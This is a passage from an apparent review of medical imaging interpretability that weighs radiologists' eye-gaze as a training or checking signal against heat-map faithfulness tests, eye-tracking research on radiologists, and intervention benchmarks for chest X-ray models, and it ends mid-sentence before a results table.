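Bang and colleagues also scored 195 networks that classify everyday photographs. The IoU scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because transformers' gradient maps come out in blocks. Scores are therefore comparable only between similar models with the same kind of map. The two versions of the score ranked the networks in nearly the same order, but neither predicted how well a network would adapt to a new set of images, which weakens the case that agreement indicates robustness.

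Averaging can also hide a failure at a single hospital. Suppose a model's maps peak in the right region in 70% of X-rays from every hospital except one, where the model always relies on a metal token instead. If that hospital supplies a tenth of the images, the overall score falls only from 0.70 to 0.63. A separate average for each hospital would show the failure.

In *Is our attention misplaced*, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) propose using agreement with radiologists' annotations as a performance indicator alongside accuracy. They compared a transformer with a convolutional network, and the transformer had higher agreement on both chest X-rays (94.7% versus 88.1%) and mammograms (97.0% versus 94.9%).

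These percentages overstate how well the maps match the annotations, because Zhu and colleagues counted every pixel on which the two agreed, including pixels that both left blank. If a radiologist's box covers 5% of an image, a blank map scores 95% but has an IoU of 0. On a healthy X-ray, which has no box, a blank map scores 100%. The team also made the maps with occlusion for the convolutional network and attention rollout for the transformer, and pretrained the two networks differently, so the comparison is little help in judging which design uses better evidence. On chest X-rays, the transformer had higher agreement but detected 61.3% of the abnormal cases, compared with 78.6% for the convolutional network.

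Clinicians can also check maps by eye. In one review of 100 heat maps from correct classifications by *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray model, clinicians saw attention to artifacts in 9. An accuracy score would not reveal this problem, because all 100 classifications were correct. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (2026), a review of AI for microscope slides, recommends using maps for the same kind of audit, since they may show that a model relies on tissue folds or scanner marks.

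A map that reveals no shortcut is harder to interpret than one that does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that the method may miss a shortcut nobody knows to look for. The digit and face experiments were favourable cases, because the shortcut lay outside the region that mattered. A map cannot locate a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a tint or the overall brightness typical of one scanner. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2026), a review, recommends comparing maps with expert annotations, but never as a substitute for a trial on new patients.

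Supporters of gaze supervision can reply that a check finds a fault without correcting it. A hospital that discovers its model relies on a metal token still needs a way to train a better one. Guidance also seems to do little harm to performance, since the F1 score rose in three of Faruqui and Dubey's four networks. However, they trained each configuration only once, so such small changes could be noise. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), cites work that used very few training images and found that matching Grad-CAM to expert annotations improved both the maps and the accuracy.

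The check-only rule is also hard to follow. A team that trains twenty models and picks the one with the best agreement has still optimised for agreement, though less efficiently than by training for it directly. Even Bang et al. and Zhu et al. end by suggesting that developers build their scores into training.

A compromise is to use the experts' regions to change the training images, as in the most successful of the clothing experiments, without training the heat map to match them, so that it can still serve as a check. This worked best when the shortcut was separate from the object, and much less well for the tint.

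### Signals that people do not see

Checking a model against clinicians still assumes that clinicians look at the right things. A network does not need to examine an image the way a person does, and it may find information in faint textures that a radiologist would not notice. If so, a low match could mean that the model is using something useful, and training it to match clinicians could stop it from doing so.

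Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, provided early evidence of such a difference in breast screening. They blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and measured how the answers changed. Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams, each at a random level of blur, and five networks read every exam at all nine levels. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, blurring worsened the performance of both the radiologists and the networks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less able to separate cancers from other cases. For these lesions, the networks were evidently using fine detail that the radiologists did not need.

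Much of that detail lay outside the regions that radiologists found suspicious. Seven radiologists marked up to three such regions per image in 120 of the exams, and the team then blurred only the inside or only the outside of those regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside harmed them less. This is an intervention test, so the finding does not depend on the accuracy of a heat map.

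The result shows that the networks used different information from clinicians, but not that the information was valuable. When Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images, the new networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as the originals had on sharp images. This suggests that the networks mostly didn't need the fine detail for soft tissue lesions. The team saw the difference as a problem for trust, not as a strength. The data set also included only 30 cancers of this type, and newer models may behave differently.

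The study also suggests that averaging agreement scores across types of finding can hide differences between radiologists and networks. When the team pooled microcalcifications with soft tissue lesions, radiologists and networks appeared to respond to blur in much the same way. The difference showed only when the team analysed the two types of finding separately.

Heart traces provide a clearer example of a signal that doctors do not read. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* examines a model that infers a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which doctors do not know how to do. Physicians who studied the model's heat maps could not find any meaningful part of the trace to which it consistently responded. Doctors' gaze could not supply a training target for this task, and a mismatch with where they usually look would not indicate a fault.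 This example applies only indirectly to diagnostic imaging, because an electrocardiogram is not a scan and inferring sex is not a diagnosis.

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, a study with gastroenterologists, one doctor found heat maps useful for checking whether the model focused on the same area as clinicians. Another thought that judging maps this way could make them less useful, because a model does not necessarily interpret an image as a doctor does.

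Gaze supervision might also pass on human blind spots. In REFLACX, individual radiologists missed some findings that most of their group reported. If a radiologist never looks at a faint nodule, the gaze map has low values there, and a squared-error loss penalises the model for highlighting it. The loss on the diagnostic label may still reward the model for using the nodule, in which case the two parts of the loss conflict.

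Supporters can reply that the weight λ can be small enough for a strong diagnostic signal to outweigh the gaze term, and that gaze from several readers can fill in what one of them overlooked. They can also cite Makino and colleagues' retrained networks as a case where losing the non-human signal reduced performance only slightly.

Their best reply is that a signal people do not see can also be a shortcut, such as the hospital clues in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. A heat map alone is not enough to tell a subtle sign of disease from a trace of the scanner, since either may appear as a bright patch where no radiologist looked. Testing the model at other hospitals gives better evidence, because a real sign of disease should keep most of its predictive value there, unlike a trace of the scanner. This reply supports caution about signals people do not see, but it doesn't show that training on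 gaze would remove the harmful ones and keep the rest.

### Heat maps and single decisions

In a 2021 article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raised another objection, questioning what a clinician can learn from the map of one patient's scan. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but not that they can support an individual decision. A user often cannot tell whether the explanation for one case makes sense and falls back on unjustified intuition.

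A heat map gives only a location. For example, it might highlight the lower left lung of a patient whom the model has labeled with pneumonia. A radiologist who sees a cloudy area there might assume that the model responded to it, but the model may have responded to a rib edge, a tube or the texture of the image in the same place.

After-the-fact explanations of a model's output give users only "ersatz understanding", according to Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) says a saliency map can hide a model's weakness most effectively when it fits clinical intuition. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked with Saporta and colleagues on a benchmark of saliency methods, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps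 are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations, but they largely concede this point for images. They note that if a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised a kidney or something else in that spot. They think explanations of single cases work better for health records, where items such as glucose levels have a clear meaning. They also argue that users who misuse explanations need better training, and that misuse is no more a reason to abandon explanations than the frequent misuse of p-values is a reason to abandon significance tests. Developers can also use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial.

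The critics are closer to the check-only position than the title of the 2021 article suggests. In a 2020 seminar, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned that explanations can lead doctors to trust wrong advice, but she recommended them for audits for flaws and biases. An average map over thousands of images is a tool for that kind of audit, but averaging removes only errors that vary from image to image, so any consistent error in the maps remains.

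Supporters of gaze supervision can answer that nobody needs to see the map, because the gaze term shapes what the model learns and a hospital can judge the finished model by its diagnoses. This is harder to argue for GazeX, whose developers want radiologists to follow its sequence of regions. The mask in ItpCtrl-AI gives readers better grounds for interpreting the map, but it doesn't show what the classifier recognised in the area that remains.

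### Five questions that divide the positions

The disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

1. **Does an expert's gaze mark the evidence for a diagnosis?** Both training and checking against gaze assume that it does, at least roughly. If gaze mostly reflects a search routine, a close match would show only that the model's map follows the routine.

2. **Does a heat map show what the model used?** The check-only position depends heavily on this, because an unfaithful map could hide a shortcut or raise a false alarm. Gaze supervision that works through the map has the same weakness.

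3. **Does a closer match make a model more accurate, robust or fair?** Supporters expect improvements, especially with little training data or at new hospitals. Critics expect losses wherever the model had been using real signals that people miss.

4. **Can a model look in the right place and reason wrongly?** If this is common, even a faithful map with high agreement offers little reassurance, and only tests that change the image can expose the fault.

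5. **Do clinicians decide better when shown where the model looked?** A map could help them catch the model's errors, or it could make wrong answers more convincing. The answer matters most for systems that display the map during a reading, and much less for developers who use it only to audit a model.

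## Does an expert's gaze mark the evidence for a diagnosis?

Training a model on an expert's gaze and checking a model against it both treat the places the expert looked at as the evidence for the expert's judgement. But an eye tracker records only where the eyes pointed. Psychologists were studying how much this reveals about radiologists' judgements decades before anyone trained a network on gaze.

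### What experts look at that others do not

Some research supports the premise that an expert's gaze marks the evidence for a diagnosis. In *Where Do Neurologists Look When Viewing Brain CT Images?*, Matsumoto, Terao and colleagues (2011) tracked the eyes of 12 neurologists and 12 controls, who were nurses, technologists, psychologists and medical students. Each person viewed six brain CT images (X-ray cross-sections) for 20 seconds each and tried to diagnose a stroke. Software also mapped which parts of each image stood out most by contrast alone. Matsumoto and colleagues call this a saliency map, but it describes the image, not a diagnostic model.

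On one image, only the controls concentrated on the most striking spot, a harmless calcium deposit that comes with age. The neurologists spent longer on a faint area of damage that can mean a major artery is blocked. Nine of the 12 neurologists looked at this area, compared with three of the controls, and the neurologists took a median of 11.5 seconds to reach it. Medical knowledge evidently guided their gaze, as well as contrast.

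The evidence is weaker than it seems. The study used only six images, and the team chose the faint area for its statistical test because the neurologists' gaze had concentrated there, which made the test more likely to show a difference between the groups.

Another image in the study gives the premise less support. Neurologists and controls spent about the same time looking at the main lesion, a large bleed, yet all 12 neurologists diagnosed the image correctly and none of the controls did. The gaze maps were not identical, since the neurologists looked longer at some blood that had leaked into the middle of the brain.

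### Looking at a finding and missing it

Experts also look at lesions they then fail to report. In the 1970s, Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and used gaze to divide the missed nodules into three groups. As *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains, a miss was a search error if the radiologist never looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. It was a recognition error if the radiologist looked there for less than 600 milliseconds, apparently without picking out the nodule from its background. A longer look meant a decision error, in which the radiologist examined the nodule and wrongly dismissed it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

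The radiologists had therefore looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed. According to the review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, radiologists' fixations also cluster densely on normal spots that they wrongly report, much as they do on real nodules. A gaze map can thus be equally bright over a nodule the radiologist reported, a nodule the radiologist dismissed and a normal spot mistaken for a nodule, so a long look is better evidence that the radiologist suspected disease than that disease was present.

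Suspicion is still useful information. In the same review, 80% of positive reports on chest X-rays followed more than three seconds of looking, while radiologists cleared most normal spots within one second. When researchers showed radiologists where their gaze had lingered and let them read the image again, performance improved by 16%. This partly answers the worry that a model trained on gaze would miss what radiologists miss, because the gaze map of a radiologist who missed a nodule often still marks it. Gaze maps don't help with search errors, where the radiologist never looked at the nodule, and help little with recognition errors, where the look was brief and so appears faint on the map.

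The 600-millisecond limit is crude. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single limit may put errors in the wrong group. The split of 30, 25 and 45% applies to nodules on chest X-rays, and the proportions vary with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT, and almost no search errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon.

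A well-known experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) suggests that experts can look at something without noticing it. In the experiment, 24 radiologists scrolled through stacks of chest CT images, searching for nodules. The last stack included a picture of a gorilla, visible on five slices, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report that viewers spent nearly six seconds on those slices on average, and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla itself. Most of the misses therefore appear to be recognition errors.

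A gaze map from one of these readings would show a spot on the gorilla, although the gorilla did not influence the report. Radiologists have objected that they know an unexpected tumour might appear in a lung, but a gorilla would not. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology, some of which used realistic findings such as a large breast mass. The gorilla study shows that an expert can look straight at something obvious and not register it, but Kundel and Nodine's figures are a better guide to how often this happens with disease.

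### Seeing a finding without looking at it

People also see more than the spot they fixate. Wu and Wolfe use the term "useful field of view" for the area around a fixation from which a person can take in what a task requires. One study of faint lung nodules put the radius of this field at 3.5 degrees of visual angle. In another, viewers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and detection fell by half for nodules 5 degrees from where they were looking.

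Gaze maps usually mark only a small area around each fixation. REFLACX, for example, draws each fixation as a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of one degree. At 3.5 degrees from the fixation, the Gaussian has fallen to exp(−3.5²/2), or about 0.2% of its peak, so the map would be almost blank at a distance where a radiologist could still detect a nodule.

Experts seem to depend on this wider view more than novices do. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* collects many studies in which experts spent less time on each image and made fewer fixations, with longer jumps between them. Wu and Wolfe also cite a study of lung CT in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part held 75% of the nodules.

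Radiologists can even judge an image before their eyes have moved. Kundel and Nodine showed them chest X-rays for only 200 milliseconds. *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces* gives their sensitivity, d′, as about 1.0, compared with 2.5 when they could look freely. This measure is the distance between the average impression made by normal images and by abnormal ones, in standard deviations, so 0 is guessing. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, it converts to an AUC:

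AUC = Φ( d′ / √2 )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 0.76 for the glimpse and 0.96 for free viewing. With a single glimpse, radiologists therefore got more than half of the way from guessing to their performance with free viewing.

A radiologist's first impression of a mammogram may not be tied to any location. In experiments that Wu and Wolfe describe, radiologists who saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but did no better than chance when asked to mark the most suspicious place. They could also pick out women with cancer from an image of the opposite breast, which had no lesion. A second team found the effect in mammograms taken three years before the women had any obvious sign of cancer.

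This impression seems to come from something in the overall texture of the breast, which no fixation can mark. A model that relied on the same evidence might therefore match radiologists' gaze poorly. Chest X-rays may be similar. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists did worse when the images were upside down, even with more time, which suggests that they normally rely on the layout of the whole chest.

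### Gaze on PET/CT scans

*GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that cancer specialists reading a scan spend very little of their time looking at tumours, so their gaze doesn't mark only the evidence for a diagnosis. The dataset covers 346 whole-body PET/CT scans of patients with lymphoma, lung cancer or melanoma. One of six trainees and one of seven specialists read each scan, while a tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. Tumours usually take up a lot of it, but so do inflamed lymph nodes and some kinds of fat, and readers check each bright spot against the anatomy on the CT.

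The readers looked at tumours for less than 8% of the time. They spent far more time searching the rest of the body, which Wu and colleagues interpret as looking for supporting clues. The readers must also have spent some of that time confirming that normal regions were normal.

Tumours are small, so 8% of viewing time can still be a strong preference. If they filled 1% of the body, a reader looking around at random would spend only 1% of the time on them. The tracker also probably missed many looks. When readers pressed a key to select a lesion, and so were certainly attending to it, the last recorded gaze point fell on the lesion in only 6% of cases. On average it was 1.1 degrees away. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the eye moving around a target instead of resting on it.

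They then tested whether the gaze could help a model by training nnU-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in 3D scans, once with the scans alone and once with gaze as an extra input. The gaze input was a 3D grid of how often either reader had looked at each point in the body. They divided the scans into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four.

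The main score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. Like IoU, it runs from 0 to 1, but it scores partial overlap higher.

| | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | 0.601 | 0.682 |
| Share of marked lesions that were real | 0.506 | 0.665 |
| Share of real lesions found | 0.774 | 0.857 |

The gain is large, with false marks falling from about half of all marks to a third, but Wu and colleagues warn against treating it as strong evidence. The same class of readers supplied both the gaze data and the reference outlines, so the network may have scored better partly by learning biases the two shared.

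The way the readers made the outlines adds to this concern. To mark a lesion, a reader looked at it and pressed a key, and the software proposed the box closest to the last gaze point. The gaze input therefore included the looks used to make the outlines. A different team had already outlined the tumours on all these scans for an earlier dataset, and scoring the network against those outlines would be a cleaner test.

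The experiment also doesn't show which part of the gaze helped. Wu and colleagues consider the result consistent with useful information in the readers' search patterns, but it is equally consistent with the network ignoring the search and using only the looks at tumours. Retraining the network without those looks would distinguish the two explanations. Like any model that takes gaze as input, the network also needs a person to look at every new scan.

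Another experiment tested whether gaze reveals when a reader settles on a lesion. A model used one or two seconds of gaze and the matching images to distinguish these moments from looks at other bright spots during the search. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Evidently, readers often make the same kind of eye movement when searching and when deciding.

### Which finding a fixation belongs to

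The problem is worse in the chest X-ray datasets that most gaze-supervised models use, because the radiologists viewed each image freely and looked for every kind of abnormality at once. *GazeSearch* notes that the fixations often cover more than 80% of the lungs even when the abnormality is much smaller, and that one fixation can be relevant to several findings. A radiologist who pauses at the lung base might be checking for fluid, pneumonia or a collapsed section of lung.

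Asking the radiologists afterwards would probably not settle whether their gaze marked the evidence for a diagnosis. In an experiment Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed an everyday scene for three seconds and then marked 12 places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate about their own gaze than when they guessed where someone else had looked.

The GazeSearch team instead wrote software that rebuilds a separate sequence for each finding, in four steps:

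1. Discard every fixation made after the radiologist's last sentence about the finding. More than 340 can remain.
2. Look up which parts of the chest the finding affects, in a table that an experienced radiologist has reviewed, and take the boxes around those parts on the X-ray.
3. Start from the last fixation inside a box and work backwards, merging neighbouring fixations that lie within two degrees of each other. Keep at most seven points, including an artificial first one at the centre of the image.
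4. Drop the earliest points until the rest spend at least as much time inside the boxes as outside.

The last two steps rely on studies of everyday photographs, in which people's later fixations tend to be longer and to land on the object they are looking for. To check whether the software had discarded anything useful, the team gave a classifier either all the fixations or only the rebuilt sequences. Its AUC was 0.81 in both cases, compared with 0.76 without gaze. The full set covered 91% of the lung area on average and the rebuilt sequences covered 44%, which suggests that much of the discarded gaze added nothing this classifier could use.

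This does not show that the sequences capture what the radiologist was thinking. They end in the correct part of the chest because the software makes them end there, so their position is not evidence that gaze marks the finding. The software also uses the radiologist's report, so the sequences may have given the classifier part of the answer.

In a later project, *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled the same public recordings under three different assumptions about how radiologists search an image. The first is that they work through a checklist, one finding at a time. The second is that they look around and report whatever they find, so a fixation can count towards every finding they mention later. The third is that they combine a quick scan of the whole image with a focused search. The team could not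 rule out any of the three, and the choice of assumption changes which finding a given fixation supports.

### How far readers agree

If gaze followed the evidence closely, radiologists reading the same image should look in much the same places. For the GazeX paper, Lee and colleagues compared where five radiologists looked on the same 41 chest X-rays. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and the four central cells, over the lungs and heart, consistently received the most viewing time. The radiologists' smoothed gaze maps were also very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

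The radiologists' eye paths were less alike. Lee and colleagues correlated the horizontal and vertical positions along these paths and found only moderate agreement.

Coarse gaze maps of chest X-rays can match even when the radiologists are interested in different things. Suppose two radiologists view an X-ray divided into a four-by-four grid. Each spends 80% of the time evenly on the four central cells and the other 20% evenly on six outer cells, with no outer cell in common. Their maps have a cosine similarity of 0.96 because the central cells dominate the calculation. Even within a central cell, one radiologist could be studying a nodule and the other a rib, since each cell is almost 9 centimetres wide on an X-ray that spans 35 centimetres of the patient.

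Readers have more freedom with other kinds of image, and their gaze paths vary widely. In *Visual Search Patterns in 3D Pancreatic Imaging* (2026), two radiologists examined the head, body and tail of the pancreas on CT, but in no consistent order. In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph node slides, and invited them back a year later. One pathologist's gaze differed between two readings of the same slides. Another gave a diagnosis without looking at the whole tumour, presumably because part of it was enough.

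Gaze can still be useful when readers' paths differ, since two readers can reach the same evidence by different routes. But a model trained to copy one reader's path will also learn viewing habits that the diagnosis did not require. Averaging several readers' gaze maps removes some of these habits, though on chest X-rays it also makes the result more like the general pattern that fits almost any chest.

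Gaze is therefore a reasonable guide to which regions experts inspect and, where they look for a long time, to what they find suspicious. It doesn't show what they concluded or everything they saw, and gaze recorded during free viewing can seldom be matched to a single finding. To find out what a radiologist's judgement depends on, researchers need to change the image and see whether the judgement changes, as they would when testing a model. Makino and colleagues did this by blurring mammograms for both human readers and networks.

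## Does a heat map show what the model used?

Comparing a model's heat map with a radiologist's gaze reveals something about the model only if the map accurately shows what the model used. Nobody has a list of the pixels a network used, so researchers have to test the map indirectly, by damaging the model or changing the image.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing a heat map by replacing the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, with random numbers. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal. If the map hardly changes, it wasn't showing what the network had learned.

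The team scrambled the weights of the network's layers one after another, from the output down to the input, and redrew the map after each step. They also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest intact. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a gradient map that drops negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM.

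In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images at random and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what distinguishes one class from another, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as a sensible explanation would. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a map stays the same afterwards, they argue, it was not explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

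The maps that failed look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A chest X-ray has many edges in places a radiologist would care about, such as the border of the heart. Maps from other methods can also mislead the eye. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, still showed the shape of a bird after several of the model's layers had been randomized. Only the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, had lost all relation to the original map.

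Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the randomisation test on chest X-rays, with eight methods and two conditions, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung). A method passed if scrambling the model's weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, located the disease best of the eight but failed for both conditions, so the most plausible maps came from a method that failed a test of faithfulness.

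Arun and colleagues also made a fixed map without using a model, by averaging the radiologists' annotations from earlier images. They scored every map by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465, higher than every method except XRAI (0.519). For pneumothorax, it scored 0.142, as good as or better than most methods. Disease tends to appear in the same parts of the chest, so a map can locate it fairly well without any information about the patient or the network.

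Passing the randomisation test proves much less than failing it, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and the map could still highlight the wrong pixels. Guided backpropagation failed for Adebayo and colleagues but passed on both of Arun and colleagues' chest X-ray datasets. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. When each image held several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Signal or noise* reports that, on electrocardiograms, most methods' maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals once the weights were random, but maps from guided backpropagation and two other gradient methods kept a little correlation.

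### Scoring maps against radiologists' outlines

Much of the evidence on heat maps in medicine comes from a simpler comparison between the map and an outline of the disease. The best-known example, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), tested seven heat map methods on ten findings, using networks trained only on labels. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same X-rays to show how closely one expert could be expected to match another.

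All seven methods located disease less well than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its average IoU with the reference was 26.6% lower than theirs. In the pointing game, which checks only the map's highest point, it scored 29.4% lower. The results varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation. It did worst on small findings and on long or irregular ones. Saporta and colleagues suspect the cause is its coarse grid, which had 14 by 14 cells in their networks.

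Like gaze agreement, these scores measure plausibility, because the outlines were drawn by people who had no contact with the network. A poor overlap could mean that the network used a shortcut, that the map misrepresents what the network used, or both. Saporta and colleagues worry most about the second case, because a hospital would reject a good model over a bad map. A good overlap is also ambiguous, as the fixed picture in Arun and colleagues' study shows.

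The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, illustrate this ambiguity. The network detected the devices with an AUC of 0.969, one of its best scores, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on a device in only 35.7% of cases. The grid may be too coarse to trace a thin tube, or the network may have inferred the tube from other signs that the patient was very ill, and the overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations.

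### Attention maps

A transformer uses its attention weights to compute its answer, so some researchers expect attention maps to be more faithful than maps calculated afterwards. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compares attention maps with Grad-CAM and with a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that traces relevance back through all the layers. The comparison used collections of bowel polyp images, breast MRI scans, oesophagus images and bone X-rays, so it extends the evidence beyond the chest. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images from each collection.

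For each collection, the team trained one transformer from scratch and three that had been pretrained on everyday photographs in different ways. Attention maps had a higher IoU with the boxes than Grad-CAM in 15 of the 16 combinations of transformer and collection. Chefer's method had a higher IoU than attention maps for all 12 pretrained transformers, though attention maps were usually better at placing their highest point inside the box.

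This ranking is also based on plausibility, and Chung and colleagues warn that scoring against expert annotations may pick out the wrong method. In their polyp results, for example, two of the transformers were 99.7% and 99.6% accurate, but the attention map's highest point fell inside the expert's box in 36% of images for the first and 96% for the second. The first transformer may have found polyps from their surroundings, or it may have used the polyps themselves and its last layer's attention weights were a poor guide to that. Someone would have to change the images to find out which explanation is right.

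### Changing the image

An intervention test measures directly what the output depends on. For a single X-ray it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record its score for the finding.
2. Mask, blur or repaint one region, and run the model again.
3. Go back to the original, make the same kind of edit to a control region of equal size elsewhere, and run the model a third time.
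4. Compare the two changes in the score.

Suppose the score for pneumonia falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when software repaints a cloudy area, and from 0.90 to 0.80 when it repaints an equal area of clear lung. Editing alone seems to lower the score by about 0.10, so the cloudy area accounts for the other 0.40 of the drop. Without the clear lung as a control, a researcher would have attributed the full 0.50 to the cloudy area.

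Repainting the region a radiologist outlined shows whether the model depends on the disease, while repainting the brightest part of a heat map shows whether the map marked something that affected the model's score. A large drop in the score is easier to interpret than a small one. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, repainting one may leave the score unchanged because the other provides enough evidence, even if the model normally uses both.

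The main weakness of these tests is that an edited image may be unlike any real one. For example, if a black square covers part of the lung, a network that was not trained on such images may respond to the square instead of to the missing lung. Repainting the area looks more natural, but it can leave traces of the disease or add new marks.

In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) used software to erase lesions from five kinds of medical image, and used the same software to make control edits of the same shape elsewhere in each image. Nine leading commercial models still reported the finding in 41% to 62% of the images with lesions erased. On chest X-rays, Claude Opus 5.5 was no more likely to stop reporting the finding after the lesion was erased than after a control edit.

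If the software had really removed the lesion, that result suggests that the model was ignoring it. Gurram also showed 32 of the erased images to two trainee physicians without telling them which images had been edited, and they still saw the finding in 54.7% of their readings. On chest X-rays, they saw it in 9 of 12 readings of erased images and in 7 of 12 readings of X-rays that had never had a lesion. The sample is tiny and the readers were inexperienced, but the software may not have removed the disease from the chest X-rays at all. Bowel polyps were the only finding for which the readings indicated that the erasing had worked, and the commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

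A network can also learn to recognise the editing. Gurram trained one model on images with erased lesions and no control edits. When software not used in training edited a spot away from the lesion, the model missed 43.2% of lesions that were still fully visible. It had evidently learned to classify edited images as healthy. Training with control edits cut the figure to 16.0%.

Even a model trained with control edits made errors when an unfamiliar edit lay close to the lesion. Gurram repainted a ring around each lesion without touching the lesion, and the model then reported 12 of 17 chest X-ray findings as absent, though it had detected them before the edit. A control region far from the lesion would not have revealed this sensitivity to edits at the lesion's site.

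*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses another control, on everyday photographs. The researchers tell the editing program to leave the content unchanged, so any change in the image or in the model's answer comes from the program.

### Testing eleven methods on answers that depend on the finding

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used interventions to test whether heat maps find the evidence behind a model's answer. For this they wanted cases in which at least part of that evidence was known. They took 6,170 findings that experts had marked with boxes in three chest X-ray collections (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR) and turned each into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" The correct answer was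 always yes.

Each question then had to pass three filters for each model:

1. **Correct answer.** The model answers yes on the original X-ray.
2. **Finding edited out.** RadEdit, an image generator for chest X-rays, repaints the inside of the expert's boxes so that the finding is gone. The model's answer must flip to no.
3. **Background edited.** RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes, once with the instruction that the finding is absent and once with the instruction that there is no abnormality. The answer must stay yes both times.

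If a case passes all three filters, the area inside the boxes was necessary for the answer, and the answer did not change with every edit. The third filter replaces an equal-sized control region and is usually a much harsher edit, because the background makes up most of the image.

Xiong and colleagues applied the filters to six vision-language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. All six have public weights, which most of the mapping methods need. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The filters left 1,880 direct answers and 2,060 reasoned ones, and the team calls these 3,940 samples MedGround-Bench. The same question can appear several times because it may pass the filters for more than one model.

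The team then ran 11 existing methods on the samples, including Grad-CAM, attention rollout and occlusion, and turned each heat map into boxes. Precision is the share of the method's boxes that lies inside the expert's boxes, and recall is the share of the expert's boxes that the method covered. These are some of the results for direct answers, in percent:

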